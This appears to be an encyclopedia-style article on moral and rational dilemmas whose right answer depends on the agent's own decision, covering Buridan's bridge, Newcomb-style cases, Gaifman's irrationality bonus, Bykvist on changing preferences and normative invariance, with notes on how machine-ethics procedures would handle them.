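# Moral dilemmas in which an agent's own decision changes the situation it must judge

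## What makes a moral dilemma self-referential

A moral dilemma is self-referential when the facts that determine which option is right depend on the agent's own decision, on a belief or prediction about that decision, or on the verdict itself. Ethical theories usually start from a description of a situation and sort the options into right and wrong ones. This procedure fails if the description changes with the answer. A verdict may undermine itself as soon as the agent accepts it, or confirm itself whichever option it favors, and sometimes no method of calculation can find it. Examples come from ethics, decision theory, logic and machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into computers.

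### Moral dilemmas in the strict sense

Philosophers use the term "moral dilemma" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it can mean any hard moral choice. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, morality requires the agent to do each of two actions, the agent can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. The last condition excludes a case from Plato's *Republic*, in which a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. The man's duty to prevent harm clearly outweighs his duty to return the weapon. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and will have both killed if she refuses. Her case meets the condition because the same moral precept supports saving each child, and a precept cannot override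 itself.

Some philosophers deny that even Sophie faces a strict dilemma. They hold that her only requirement is to save one child or the other, which she meets whichever she picks. Sinnott-Armstrong, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Moral Dilemmas*, replies that both choices may be permissible while the requirements to save each child still conflict, since neither overrides the other.

The dispute matters because strict dilemmas conflict with two principles about obligation. Suppose an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. The principle of agglomeration implies that the agent ought to do A and B together. The principle that "ought" implies "can" then implies that the agent can do both, which is a contradiction. So anyone who believes in strict dilemmas has to give up one of these principles. The dispute also matters in practice, because a theory gives no usable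 guidance if it recommends incompatible actions, or if it has a gap and recommends nothing.

### Procedures that take the facts as given

A decision procedure is a rule or program that takes a description of a situation and returns the permissible options. Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, sort attempts to build one into top-down systems, which apply an ethical theory, bottom-up systems, which learn from labelled examples, and hybrids of the two. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, divides the field by what the machine computes. "Causal engines" work out the consequences of each action and pick the best action, "rule-followers" check actions against duties by logical inference, and "moral learners" acquire dispositions from experience. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes hybrids that learn how good or bad outcomes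 are and then feed those values into a top-down theory.

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), represent the dilemmas of a robot that looks after a patient by their ethically relevant features and the corresponding duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy, following the doctor's instructions about medication and avoiding harm. They derive a principle for weighing these duties from cases in which applied ethicists agree on the answer. The principle can then settle a new case, provided the robot already knows which features the case has.

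In 2012, Briggs pointed out in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that existing systems all assumed the robot already had the morally relevant details, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. He gave the example of a robot whose only ethical rule is never to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to the operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower. But when it is placed in front of the tower and told to go straight, it knocks the cans over, because nobody programmed it to infer that moving forward would topple them. A corrected version is fooled by an operator who claims that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. Another version stops believing anyone who has given an unethical order, which makes it useless to people who made an honest mistake. Briggs concluded that a moral machine needs a solution to the frame problem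 (working out which effects of an action matter without computing all of them) and a way to infer what its operators believe and intend.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that six large language models matched or beat non-expert humans on published moral vignettes, but that several did significantly worse than humans at picking out the morally salient features when irrelevant detail surrounded them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) later added noise to 1,000 cases and found that eight newer models named substantially the same features with the noise as without it. The second study measures consistency, and relies on earlier work for the claim that models read the cases without noise correctly.

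Briggs's complaint concerns the robot's access to the facts. The red tower's color and owner stay the same whatever the robot concludes, so a perfect sensor and an honest operator would fully resolve the complaint. They would not resolve a self-referential dilemma, because the agent's own decision changes the situation it must judge.

### Two kinds of dependence

Every act has consequences, so some facts always depend on the agent's decision, but this dependence alone does not make a dilemma self-referential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student who reasons that he should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on his chances. If passing is worth 10, the effort of studying subtracts 2, and the chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.4 without,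 then studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying has 0.4 × 10 = 4. The outcome depends on what the student does, but his decision does not change the two chances or the ranking they produce, so he can complete the comparison before he decides.

The trouble starts when the comparison itself changes with the choice. A little notation makes this exact. Let d be a decision, and let c(d) be the facts that come with having made it. These include facts that d does not cause, such as a correct prediction of d that someone made yesterday. Let V be the decision procedure, which maps facts to the set of permissible options. Then d is a stable decision if

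d ∈ V(c(d)),

that is, if the procedure still approves d once it takes into account the facts that come with d. For the student, c(d) is the same list of chances and values for both options, so whatever V recommends is automatically stable. Once c(d) varies, there may be no stable decision, exactly one, or several.

An official in a town that expects a flood must send the hospital's buses out by the north road or the south road. An hour ago the residents, hoping for a police escort, set out along whichever road they expected her to choose, and they know her well enough to be right. The numbers count the patients who get out in time.

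| | Residents expected north: c(north) | Residents expected south: c(south) |
|---|---|---|
| Send buses north | 20 | 60 |
| Send buses south | 60 | 20 |

If she decides on north, the north road is full and V returns south. If she decides on south, V returns north. Each decision is self-frustrating, meaning that it gives her reason to choose otherwise as soon as she makes it or expects to make it. But if the traffic built up only after her announcement and because of it, she could count the jam among the consequences of each option, as the student does with his chances, and find that the options tie.

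She must also open one of two shelters. Volunteers have already carried food and blankets to the shelter they expected her to open, and again they guessed right. The numbers show how many people each shelter can look after.

| | Volunteers expected east: c(east) | Volunteers expected west: c(west) |
|---|---|---|
| Open east | 500 | 100 |
| Open west | 100 | 400 |

Here both decisions are stable and self-reinforcing, meaning that each becomes better supported once the agent makes or expects to make it. Stability gives no reason to prefer east, although 100 more people would have a bed if everyone had settled on east.

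Lastly, her own crew can guard the dyke or help at the hospital. Yesterday, a regional agency sent pumps only to the towns it expected to guard their dykes. The pumps work without the crew. Each number is a count of the people who stay safe.

| | Agency expected guarding: c(guard) | Agency expected hospital work: c(hospital) |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the dyke | 300 | 100 |
| Help at the hospital | 310 | 110 |

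Only hospital work is stable, because it saves ten more people under either set of facts. Yet 300 people are safe when the agency correctly expects the official to guard the dyke, compared with 110 when it correctly expects the official to help at the hospital. The only stable decision can therefore go with the worse result. The table has the structure of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

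The choice between the roads is not a dilemma in the strict sense, because the official never has a duty to send the buses north and a duty to send them south at the same time. She ought to send them south given one state of the roads and north given the other, so the argument from agglomeration does not apply. V also has no gap, since it gives one clear answer for every set of facts. But whichever road the official takes, her choice is wrong under V given the facts that come with it, so the reply that some philosophers give to Sophie's case, that she should simply do one or the other, fails here too.

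With two options and a completed table, anyone can look for stable decisions by checking each cell. In other cases, completing the table is the hard part. For example, if c(d) includes what an arbitrary computer program will do, there may be a stable decision, a d that belongs to V(c(d)), but no single algorithm can identify one in every such case because the underlying problem is undecidable.

### How a decision gets into the facts

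The flood cases all run through other people's predictions. There are several further routes:

- A promise or rule can mention the decision. In Buridan's bridge, a fourteenth-century puzzle, a bridge-keeper makes a vow about a traveller's next statement, and the traveller makes a statement that leaves him no way to keep it.
- The act can change the agent's preferences, and so change the scale that the agent uses to judge it.
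- The agent's own expectation of what it will do can count among the facts.
- Someone else can predict the decision and act first. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* traces the standard example, a man who meets death in Damascus, to a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper.
- A program can read the verdict and respond to it, possibly by doing the reverse.

Philosophers disagree most about the agent's own expectations. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) use "ought" in a sense that depends on what a person believes. In this sense, a hungry guest who has no idea that the canapés contain botulism ought to eat them. Hare and Hedden examine theories on which what someone ought to do at a certain time sometimes depends on what they believe they will do at that time. They call this Decision Dependence.

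Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can hold such a belief while still making a decision. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, contrasts predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. You expect to lose in both cases, but predicting and deciding are different mental acts. Isaac Levi went further and held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that while an agent deliberates, it has no degrees of belief about which option it will take. James Joyce answered that a deliberating agent can reasonably assign probabilities to its own acts. If Levi is right, the agent's expectation of its present choice cannot be among the facts in c(d).

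That would remove less than it seems to, because the residents can predict the official whether or not she can predict herself. Levi's claim also concerns only the choice under deliberation, so an agent may still have expectations about what it will do next month. White (2020) argues in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* that such expectations affect what one ought to do now, because imperfect agents are responsible for managing their predictable failings.

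### Three decision theories

The table of pumps also shows where the main theories of rational choice part company. Each is a view about what V should be.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the option it expects to cause the best outcome. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) writes the value of an act A as U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does.

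According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the option that would be the best news about the outcome. To evaluate an option A, the agent weights each possible state of the world by its probability given that they do A, whether or not doing A influences that state.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) presented FDT as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory, in which the agent evaluates possible outputs of its procedure rather than physical actions.

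Suppose that the agency's forecasts are right nine times in ten. Under CDT, the pumps are either in town or not, and the official's choice cannot change that. If p is her probability that they are there, guarding the dyke is worth 100 + 200p and hospital work is worth 110 + 200p, so hospital work is worth ten more whatever p is. EDT favours guarding, which it values at 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 100 = 280, over hospital work, which it values at 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 310 = 130. FDT also favours guarding if the agency made its forecast by modelling how the official decides. FDT and EDT can disagree when the choice and the good state merely share a cause, as when one medical condition causes both a habit and an illness. EDT, at least in its simple form, counts the lower chance of illness among people who give up the habit as a reason to give it up, while FDT gives that correlation no weight.

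Much of the disagreement is about what belongs in c(d). CDT holds the pumps fixed, but the official's opinion about them can shift as she decides. In the choice between the roads, she therefore keeps changing her mind. If she is 90 per cent sure that the residents expected north, then north is worth 24 and south 56, but leaning south makes her reconsider where they went. EDT and FDT hold fixed the link between choice and forecast. On those theories the two roads tie at 20 patients each, and the east shelter beats the west by 500 to 400. But such a comparison needs one scale of value for both options, and when an act changes the agent's preferences, it is unclear which scale to use.

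## A promise or a reward that no decision can satisfy

The flood official could not settle on a road because the residents could predict her choice. Buridan's bridge raises the same problem without a predictor, because a promise alone links the decision to the facts that determine whether it is right. The French philosopher Jean Buridan discussed the puzzle in his *Sophismata*, a collection of logical problems from the first half of the fourteenth century.

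### Buridan's bridge

Plato guards a bridge that Socrates begs to cross. Annoyed, Plato swears to let him cross if the first thing Socrates says is true, and to throw him into the water if it is false. Socrates says, "You will throw me into the water."

The oath would cause no difficulty with most statements. If Socrates had said that it was raining, Plato could have checked the weather, which doesn't depend on his decision. But Socrates's actual statement is about Plato's decision, so whether it is true is part of c(d). Let V be the procedure "keep the oath".

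| Plato's decision d | Socrates's statement under c(d) | V(c(d)) |
|---|---|---|
| Throw him in | true | let him cross |
| Let him cross | false | throw him in |

Neither decision belongs to the set that V returns for it, so neither is stable. The decision and the situation are also more tightly linked than in the flood, where the residents might for once guess wrong and leave the official a clear road. No such error can help Plato, because his own action makes Socrates' statement true or false. If Socrates had said "You will let me cross", both decisions would have been stable.

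Suppose a program guards the bridge and must establish whether Socrates' statement is true before it acts. The statement is about the program's own next action, so checking it requires working out that action. Under the oath, the action depends on whether the statement is true, so the program calls the same routine again with the same input and never reaches an output. A time limit does not help. If the program treats every unverified statement as false, it throws Socrates in and makes the statement true. If it treats unverified statements as true, it lets him cross and makes the statement false. Doing nothing forever also breaks the oath, because Socrates then spoke falsely and was never thrown in.

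The loop and the instability are separate faults. The program would also loop on "You will let me cross", although either action would keep the oath. A better program would test each action in turn by working out whether the statement would then be true and whether the action would keep the oath. After two checks it would stop, having found that both actions keep the oath if the statement is "You will let me cross" and that neither does if it is "You will throw me into the water". This works because each action's effect on the statement is easy to calculate. That is not always the case when the facts include a program that acts against a verdict on itself.

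The closest relative in logic is the liar paradox, which comes from a sentence such as "This sentence is not true". Socrates's sentence does not mention truth at all, but the oath has the same effect indirectly, as Égré points out in *Truth and Falsity in Buridan's Bridge* (2022). Write W for "Plato throws Socrates into the water". The statement is true if and only if W. Plato keeps his oath only if W holds exactly when the statement is not true. Together these give

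W if and only if not W.

The bridge does have a premise that the liar lacks, namely that Plato will keep his oath.

The crocodile dilemma is much older. Lucian of Samosata attributed it to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. A crocodile steals a baby and promises to return it if the mother correctly says whether he will eat it. She says that he will. She argues that he must return the baby whether she is right or wrong, and he argues equally well that he need not. The crocodile should still return the baby, whatever he promised, because he had no right to it. The rule "keep the promise" gives no stable decision here, but a fuller moral procedure that includes a duty to return stolen children does.

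### What Plato ought to do

Buridan asked whether Socrates' statement is true, whether Plato's oath is true, and what Plato has to do. He answered that the oath is false, and Égré shows that this follows by ordinary classical logic from the premises that Socrates spoke, that Plato will either throw him in or not, and that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says. These premises contradict the oath because Plato will either throw in a man who spoke truly or spare a man who spoke falsely. The logician Alonzo Church, apparently unaware of Buridan's treatment, set a version of the puzzle as an exercise in 1956 and had his readers derive the same result.

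Calling the oath false means only that Plato will break it. Buridan added that Plato does not have to keep it, and that Plato should have made an exception for statements that make the promise impossible to fulfil by referring to it. This is close to the principle that "ought" implies "can".

A rule-following machine could use this answer. It runs the two checks, finds that no action keeps the oath, sets the oath aside for this case and moves on to its next rule. If that rule forbids throwing people into rivers, the machine lets Socrates cross, and the decision is stable because the truth of his statement no longer matters. A machine that reasons in classical logic needs some exception like this. If it took as certain that it would keep the oath, it could derive a contradiction, and from that it could prove any conclusion, however unrelated to the oath.

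Socrates can construct a paradox for the exception too. Suppose Plato adds that if a statement makes it impossible for him to keep the original oath, the speaker may cross. Socrates says, "You will throw me into the water, or your exception applies." Throwing him in would make this true and so break the oath. If the exception applies, Socrates spoke truly, so letting him cross keeps the oath, and the exception therefore does not apply. If the exception does not apply, letting him cross makes his statement false and breaks the oath. Both choices then break the oath, so the exception does apply. A designer can avoid this contradiction with a cruder rule that sets aside every statement about the machine's own conduct or rules, but that rule also sets aside harmless statements such as "You will let me cross."

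Buridan said that Socrates's statement is not determinately true or false until Plato acts, but Égré stresses that for Buridan it still had to be one or the other. In 1991 the philosopher Dale Jacquette went further and held that the statement is neither true *simpliciter* (without qualification) nor false *simpliciter*. Plato swore only what he would do in those two cases, so he can let Socrates cross or throw him in and keep his word either way. Jacquette admitted that this assumes Plato would agree that he meant the oath in that sense.

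One objection is that the statement is plainly true or false once Plato acts. One reply Égré considers is to distinguish the statement's status when Socrates speaks from its status after Plato acts. When Socrates speaks, "You will throw me into the water" counts as true if Plato does so in every future still open, false if he does so in none, and something in between otherwise. Plato's later action does not change the status the statement had when Socrates made it.

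A machine could follow such a rule as a three-way branch, with a default action for the middle case. But most statements about the future would fall into the middle case. A traveler who says he will be home for supper gains nothing under the oath, even if he gets home in time. The reply is also hard to apply to a machine that is a deterministic program. Its code and input already fix what it will do, so there may be only one open future when Socrates speaks. His statement then has a definite truth value, and the contradiction returns. To avoid this, the designer would have to count a future as open whenever the program cannot yet rule it out.

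Thomas Bradwardine, whose treatise on such puzzles probably influenced Buridan, held that the statement is false. In his version, only those who speak the truth may cross, and Socrates says that he will not cross. Bradwardine denied that a sentence is true whenever things are as it says, so he could call the statement false even though Socrates does not cross. This solution would be easy to program, but travelers could fairly complain if the guard punished a man for lying when he had correctly described what the guard was about to do.

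The remaining possibility is that Plato's fault was making the promise. Buridan said that Plato should not promise anything in this form, but Plato could have been careless without wronging anyone. Socrates is the most likely victim, since he received an assurance that Plato could not honor, but Socrates made it impossible to honor by his choice of words. Even if Plato owes him an apology, Plato still would not know whether to throw him in. This answer is no use to a machine already standing at the bridge, but its designers can apply it by testing the oath against awkward statements before they let the machine swear it.

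In *Don Quixote*, Sancho Panza, the governor of an island, has to judge the case. Under the island's law, travelers may cross a bridge if they swear truly about their business and are hanged if they lie, and a man has sworn that he came to die on the gallows. Sancho first proposes to hang the part of the man that lied and let the other part go. When someone objects that the man would not survive being divided, Sancho frees him, reasoning that the arguments on each side are equal and it is better to do good than evil. Égré takes this as a sign that people with no training in logic can find such a statement both true and false. He also notes that if the man had been a murderer about to kill again, Sancho could have hanged him on the same grounds. So on Sancho's view, as on Buridan's, the case has to be decided by some norm other than the oath or the law.

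### A bonus for an irrational choice

V's verdict on Plato's decision at the bridge does not affect whether Socrates spoke truly. The problem is more acute when the verdict is itself one of the facts. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) describes a man, Adam, who can take either one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. Before Adam chooses, Mr. Z tells him that he will get a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Adam knows that Mr. Z is honest and reasons perfectly.

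Without the bonus, Adam should take both boxes. So he considers taking one box as the irrational choice that will bring him $110. But taking one box to get $110 is rational, so it earns no bonus. He then considers taking both boxes as the irrational choice, and the same argument applies. He will immediately regret whatever he picks. The table simplifies the case by treating an option as irrational whenever the verdict leaves it out.

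| Options that the verdict counts as rational | One box pays | Both boxes pay | Best option given these payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes only | $110 | $20 | one box |
| One box only | $10 | $120 | both boxes |
| Either option | $10 | $20 | both boxes |
| Neither option | $110 | $120 | both boxes |

For a verdict to be stable, the last column would have to match the first, and it does not match in any row.

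Gaifman compares this with the liar paradox. On his definitions, Adam chooses irrationally if he believes another option is better, and rationally in the strong sense if he believes no other option is better. If he has neither belief, his choice falls into a "rationality gap", as the liar sentence may fall into a gap between true and false. This does not yet solve the problem, because if the bonus condition drops out, taking both boxes is the only rational choice. Taking one box is then irrational and should earn the bonus, so the original problem returns.

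Gaifman's solution is that Mr. Z's condition can play no part in Adam's deliberation, so Adam takes both boxes and leaves with $20. The condition is still meaningful to everyone else. If Adam had taken one box on a whim while believing that two were better, he would have been irrational, and Mr. Z would have paid him. Gaifman compares the condition to the philosopher G. E. Moore's example of a sentence that other people can assert but Moore cannot: there is a finch in the garden, but Moore does not believe it.

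Some people suggested to Gaifman that the game is inconsistent, because Adam wins only if he tries not to win. He replied that this would follow only if a rational Adam had some way of getting the bonus, which he does not. The game is consistent, and the most he can win is $20. Another proposal was that Adam should toss a coin, since he cannot say which option is better. But tossing a coin is a third option, and if it is the rational one, it earns no bonus, so taking both boxes is better.

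A companion case supports Gaifman's view that the condition is inert. Suppose Mr. Z instead pays $100 for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes and rightly expects the bonus. But if the second box were hard to open, he should not pay someone $11 to open it, because it contains only $10. Paying $11 to secure the bonus would be irrational, so he would not receive it.

Gaifman draws a general rule from such cases, the acyclicity principle. The reasons for choosing an option may refer to the option but not to the act of choosing it. He allows an exception for what a choice shows other people, as when someone goes to the airport so that a friend will know she made the effort. The principle permits Adam's reason for taking both boxes, which is that $20 is more than $10. It rules out the counter-argument that taking both boxes for this reason would be rational and would therefore lose the bonus.

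The principle is easier to accept in another of Gaifman's examples. Clive asks Eve for a loan. Cassandra, an excellent judge of people, warns Eve that he probably won't repay it in full, and predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve combines Cassandra's probabilities with her own, giving Cassandra's a weight of 0.8. On Gaifman's figures, the expected value of lending is then −0.86, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would falsify Cassandra's second prediction and lower her weight to, say, 0.7, which would raise the expected value of lending to 0.36. If Eve lends, Cassandra's record improves and lending looks bad again. Gaifman answers that Eve cannot rely on an expert's advice in making a choice and also treat that choice as evidence about the expert, so she should refuse. This seems right, because her refusal does not make Clive any more likely to repay. The principle is harder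 to accept in Adam's case, because following it means disregarding a true statement about how people in his position get $100.

Others accept the conflict as real. On this view, rationality sometimes requires each of two incompatible choices, just as morality seems to require Sophie to save each child. Christensen (2021), in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, cites Graham Priest's *Rational Dilemmas* (2002) for a case based on Newcomb's problem. In that case, as with the flood official's pumps, each option has an argument in its favor that does not depend on what the agent decides. Adam's options lack this independent support. Taking one box is better only on the supposition that taking two would be the rational choice, and taking two is better on the other suppositions. Priest also holds that the liar sentence is both true and false, and someone who agrees might say that taking two boxes is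 both rational and irrational. But Mr. Z would still have to hand over the $100 or keep it.

Another approach is to treat "rational" as changing its meaning during the reasoning. Koons (1992), in *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality*, argues that a liar-like paradox underlies several puzzles in game theory, especially those about agents who try to build a reputation. He proposes that context determines how to interpret paradoxical statements. This idea might apply to Adam if "rational₀" means rational when only the money in the boxes counts. Taking one box is then irrational₀. If Mr. Z pays a bonus for irrationality₀, Adam gets $110 for taking one box and $20 for taking two, so taking one box is rational₁, meaning rational when the bonus also counts. This distinction removes the contradiction, and Adam leaves with $110 instead of $20.

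However, if Mr. Z was paying for irrationality₁, taking two boxes would bring Adam $120 and taking one would bring him $10. The advice reverses again with each further level, so Adam needs to know which level Mr. Z has in mind. Mr. Z might insist that by "irrational" he means irrational when everything is taken into account, including the bonus itself. A defender of levels has to answer that the word has no such meaning.

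### A hundred lives for acting wrongly

The same device works with morality. In an invented case, a lifeguard can swim out and save one person, or stay on the beach and save nobody. A benefactor has boats that can rescue 100 other people from a sinking ferry. He has promised to send them if and only if the lifeguard acts wrongly, and he is never mistaken about right and wrong. The lifeguard uses a simple consequentialist procedure, under which an act is right if and only if no alternative would save more lives.

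If she ignores the benefactor, swimming out is right, because it saves one person and staying saves none. But then staying is wrong, so it would bring the boats and save 100, which makes it right. If staying is right, though, it brings no boats and saves nobody, while swimming out is wrong and would save 101, which makes swimming out right again. A program that recalculates until its verdict stops changing will never stop, and if a programmer limits the number of rounds, the answer depends only on whether the limit is odd or even.

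A cleverer search would not help, because every way of judging the two options leads to a contradiction. Suppose staying is wrong, and would therefore save 100 people. If swimming out is right, it saves only one person, which is worse than staying, so it is wrong. If swimming out is wrong, it saves 101, which is better than staying, so it is right. Both cases are contradictory, so staying cannot be wrong. But if staying is not wrong, it saves nobody, while swimming out saves at least one person, so staying is wrong.

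Gaifman's diagnosis does not apply to this version without changes. Mr. Z could pay his bonus because whether Adam is irrational depends on what Adam believes. The lifeguard's act is right or wrong because of its results, and the argument above never mentions her beliefs, so she cannot earn the boats even by acting on a whim. The benefactor is in Plato's position, since he has made a promise he cannot keep. What happens to the ferry depends on what he does when he discovers this. Unless the lifeguard has evidence about what he will do, she should disregard the promise and swim out.

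The diagnosis fits better if acting wrongly means doing what one believes to be worse. Gaifman extends his argument to morality, claiming that people can try to do something good but cannot try to do it for the right reasons, because they can bring about the act but not their reasons for it. In the same way, the lifeguard cannot set out to act wrongly in order to save the 100. If she stays because she expects to save them, she believes that staying is best, so she does not act wrongly and the boats do not come. Again she should swim out. A consequentialist will find this hard to accept, because a lazy lifeguard who stays to finish her lunch, knowing that she ought to swim out, saves 100 people, while a conscientious one saves a single person because under her procedure she cannot use a true piece of information.

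If the case is a dilemma in which both acts are wrong, the boats come either way, and the lifeguard saves 101 people by swimming out or 100 by staying. But the simple consequentialist procedure can never make both acts wrong, because one of them always saves at least as many people as the other and therefore counts as right. Only a theory with another source of wrongness, such as conflicting duties that neither act can fully meet, could imply that she acts wrongly whatever she does.

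Levels carry over more easily. In practice a benefactor would have to judge the lifeguard by some standard, such as a lifeguards' handbook that condemns leaving a swimmer to drown. Staying is then wrong according to the handbook, so it brings the boats, and the consequentialist procedure approves of it without any loop. But "wrong" in the promise now means something different from "wrong" in the procedure's verdict. People readily accept that a choice can be rational relative to one body of information and irrational relative to another. Many would be less willing to say this about wrongness, and could object that a benefactor who rewards breaches of a handbook is no longer rewarding wrong acts.

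## An act that changes the preferences by which it is judged

A decision can change the preferences by which the person who made it will later judge it. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) asks how someone should decide whether to marry if she knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and prefer being married if she doesn't. He explains the shift in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007). Marriage would give her perfectionist ideals that her own marriage could not meet. If she stayed single, she would have less exacting standards and find marriage attractive.

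Suppose a theory judges each act by the preferences the agent has after doing it. The numbers below come from a grid Bykvist uses for such cases. A positive number means she favors a life, zero means she is neutral about it, and a negative number means she dislikes it.

| | Her preferences if she marries: c(marry) | Her preferences if she stays single: c(single) |
|---|---|---|
| Married life | −2 | 8 |
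| Single life | 0 | 6 |

Whether she marries or stays single, she ranks the other life higher, so each option is wrong if she takes it and would have been right if she had not. Neither decision is stable, as with the flood official's two roads, but here nobody has to predict anything. The result depends only on the order within each column, so it doesn't require comparing how strong her feelings are in the two lives.

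Bykvist also describes a self-reinforcing case. A philosopher can teach at Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler, and he will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Under the same theory, either choice is right once he has made it.

These are questions of prudence when people choose for themselves, but they become moral questions when someone else has a duty to do what is best for them.

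### Normative invariance

The theory violates normative invariance, the principle that whether an act is right does not depend on whether it is performed. In *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, Gustafsson (2019) states a stronger version, on which the status of an available act does not depend on which available act the agent performs. In the notation used for the flood, V(c(d)) must be the same set for every d. This requirement differs from Decision Dependence, which concerns what an agent believes she will do. Plato's oath also violates the principle, because whichever act he performs is wrong and the other is permitted.

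Gustafsson cites Erik Carlson's *Consequentialism Reconsidered* (1995) for the principle and finds a similar idea in H. A. Prichard's *Duty and Ignorance of Fact* (1932). Prichard was mainly concerned with whether being obligatory is a property of an act. An act nobody performs does not exist, so if being obligatory were a property of the act, someone who neglected a duty would never have had it.

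The other main argument for invariance is that someone who asks what she ought to do wants an answer she can use in deciding. If the answer depends on her decision, she seems to need to know what she will do before finding out what she ought to do. Philosophers have used invariance to test theories. In his earlier paper *Combinative Consequentialism and the Problem of Act Versions*, for example, Gustafsson counts a violation of it against maximalism, the view that consequentialists should evaluate only maximally specific acts.

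Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, grants that it seems paradoxical for an act's status to depend on whether it is performed, but argues that this dependence is not paradoxical in itself. Gustafsson credits him with a different requirement, that a theory should be satisfiable. This means that an agent should always have an option that would comply with the theory if she took it. The reason is again guidance, since an agent cannot follow a theory if nothing she could do would count as following it.

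A theory is satisfiable in a situation if at least one decision d belongs to V(c(d)), that is, if there is a stable decision. Invariance guarantees this as long as V permits something, because an option permitted under every set of facts is still permitted after the agent takes it. But a theory can be satisfiable without being invariant. Suppose a couple could conceive a child whose life would be miserable, and a theory counts only the interests of people who actually exist at some time. If they conceive the child, its misery makes their act wrong. If they don't, the child never exists, so under the theory conceiving it would not have been wrong. Whether conceiving is wrong therefore depends on whether they do it, but the couple can comply with the theory by not conceiving.

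This example suggests that the argument from guidance supports satisfiability, not invariance. The theory about marriage is at fault because the woman would violate it whatever she did. Gustafsson calls this a "variance dilemma". In such a dilemma, at least one option is not wrong, and no two incompatible options are both obligatory, but each option would be wrong if the agent took it.

*Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don't!* (2008) goes further than Bykvist. It discusses how invariance is used in arguments about theories like the couple's, offers five counterexamples to it, and concludes that the principle is false and that amending it to avoid them would make it uninteresting. Invariance still has some appeal in the couple's case. If they refrain for the child's sake, they will probably think they avoided doing something wrong, and the theory implies that they are mistaken.

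### Choosing a fixed standard

One remedy is to judge by present preferences, but this can lead to a cycle of marriage and divorce. If the right-hand column describes the woman while she is single, she prefers married life by 8 to 6 and should marry. After the wedding, her preferences are those in the left-hand column, so by the same rule she should divorce. If her old preferences return when she is single again, she should then remarry. To stop the cycle, she has to give the preferences she has at one moment authority over her later ones, and it is hard to see why those she has just before the wedding should have that authority.

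Some preferences seem to apply to the future whatever the person will want by then. Bykvist, for example, wants to be honest and healthy later in life even if he has become dishonest and lazy. Other preferences depend on the person continuing to have them, as when someone wants to be married only if she would still want it once married. If she learns that she would not, she loses the preference, and the conflict disappears. But learning this would not remove a preference that expresses an ideal, such as a religious belief that marriage is sacred, because the ideal does not depend on her continuing to hold it.

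Another remedy is to count only preferences that she would have whichever option she took. In the original table there are none, so the rule gives no advice. Bykvist shows that it can also conflict with a plausible idea about well-being when it does give advice. Suppose the numbers are these instead:

| | Her preferences if she marries | Her preferences if she stays single |
|---|---|---|
| Married life | 0 | 8 |
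| Single life | −2 | 6 |

She prefers married life in both columns, so by this rule it is better for her. We can add the principle that a life is good for someone if and only if she favors it while leading it. She would favor single life while leading it but would be neutral about married life while leading it, so only single life is good for her. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is, so married life is both better and not better for her than single life.

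Bykvist resolves the contradiction by rejecting the idea that a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better for her. On his view, only her feelings about a life while she is leading it count, not how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. In the original table, this leaves only the −2 for married life and the 6 for single life, so she should stay single, and this verdict no longer changes with her choice. She will still wish that she had married, but on this view the wish does not affect which life is better for her. If she would favor each life while leading it, however, the view needs a way to compare the strength of her attitudes across different lives, and the table does not provide one.

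A theory could also rank lives by a standard independent of preferences, such as achievement or the amount of good they do. But many such theories let preferences break ties, so the original problem returns whenever marriage and single life are equally worthy. Gustafsson's main example shows that even a theory with a fixed standard of value can be impossible to satisfy. Objective act consequentialism counts an act as right if and only if no available alternative would have a better outcome. In the example, a selfish woman will become an investment banker and do little good with her money. She would do more good as a voluntary worker. But if she had chosen voluntary work, she would have been more altruistic to begin with, and would then have done the most good as a banker.

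| | Facts if she becomes a banker: she is selfish | Facts if she becomes a volunteer: she is altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Become a banker | 1 | 3 |
| Become a volunteer | 2 | 2 |

Each career is wrong if she chooses it. Her character here explains her choice and does not result from it, so if she had chosen differently, she would have had a different character.

The obvious objection is that the comparison should keep her character fixed and change only her choice. Volunteering would then beat banking by 2 to 1. Gustafsson replies that this means evaluating voluntary work by imagining a woman who chooses it against her own desires and judgment about what she has most reason to do. His reply explains well how she might have come to choose differently. But someone advising her may still reasonably ask what this selfish woman would do in each career, whatever led her to it.
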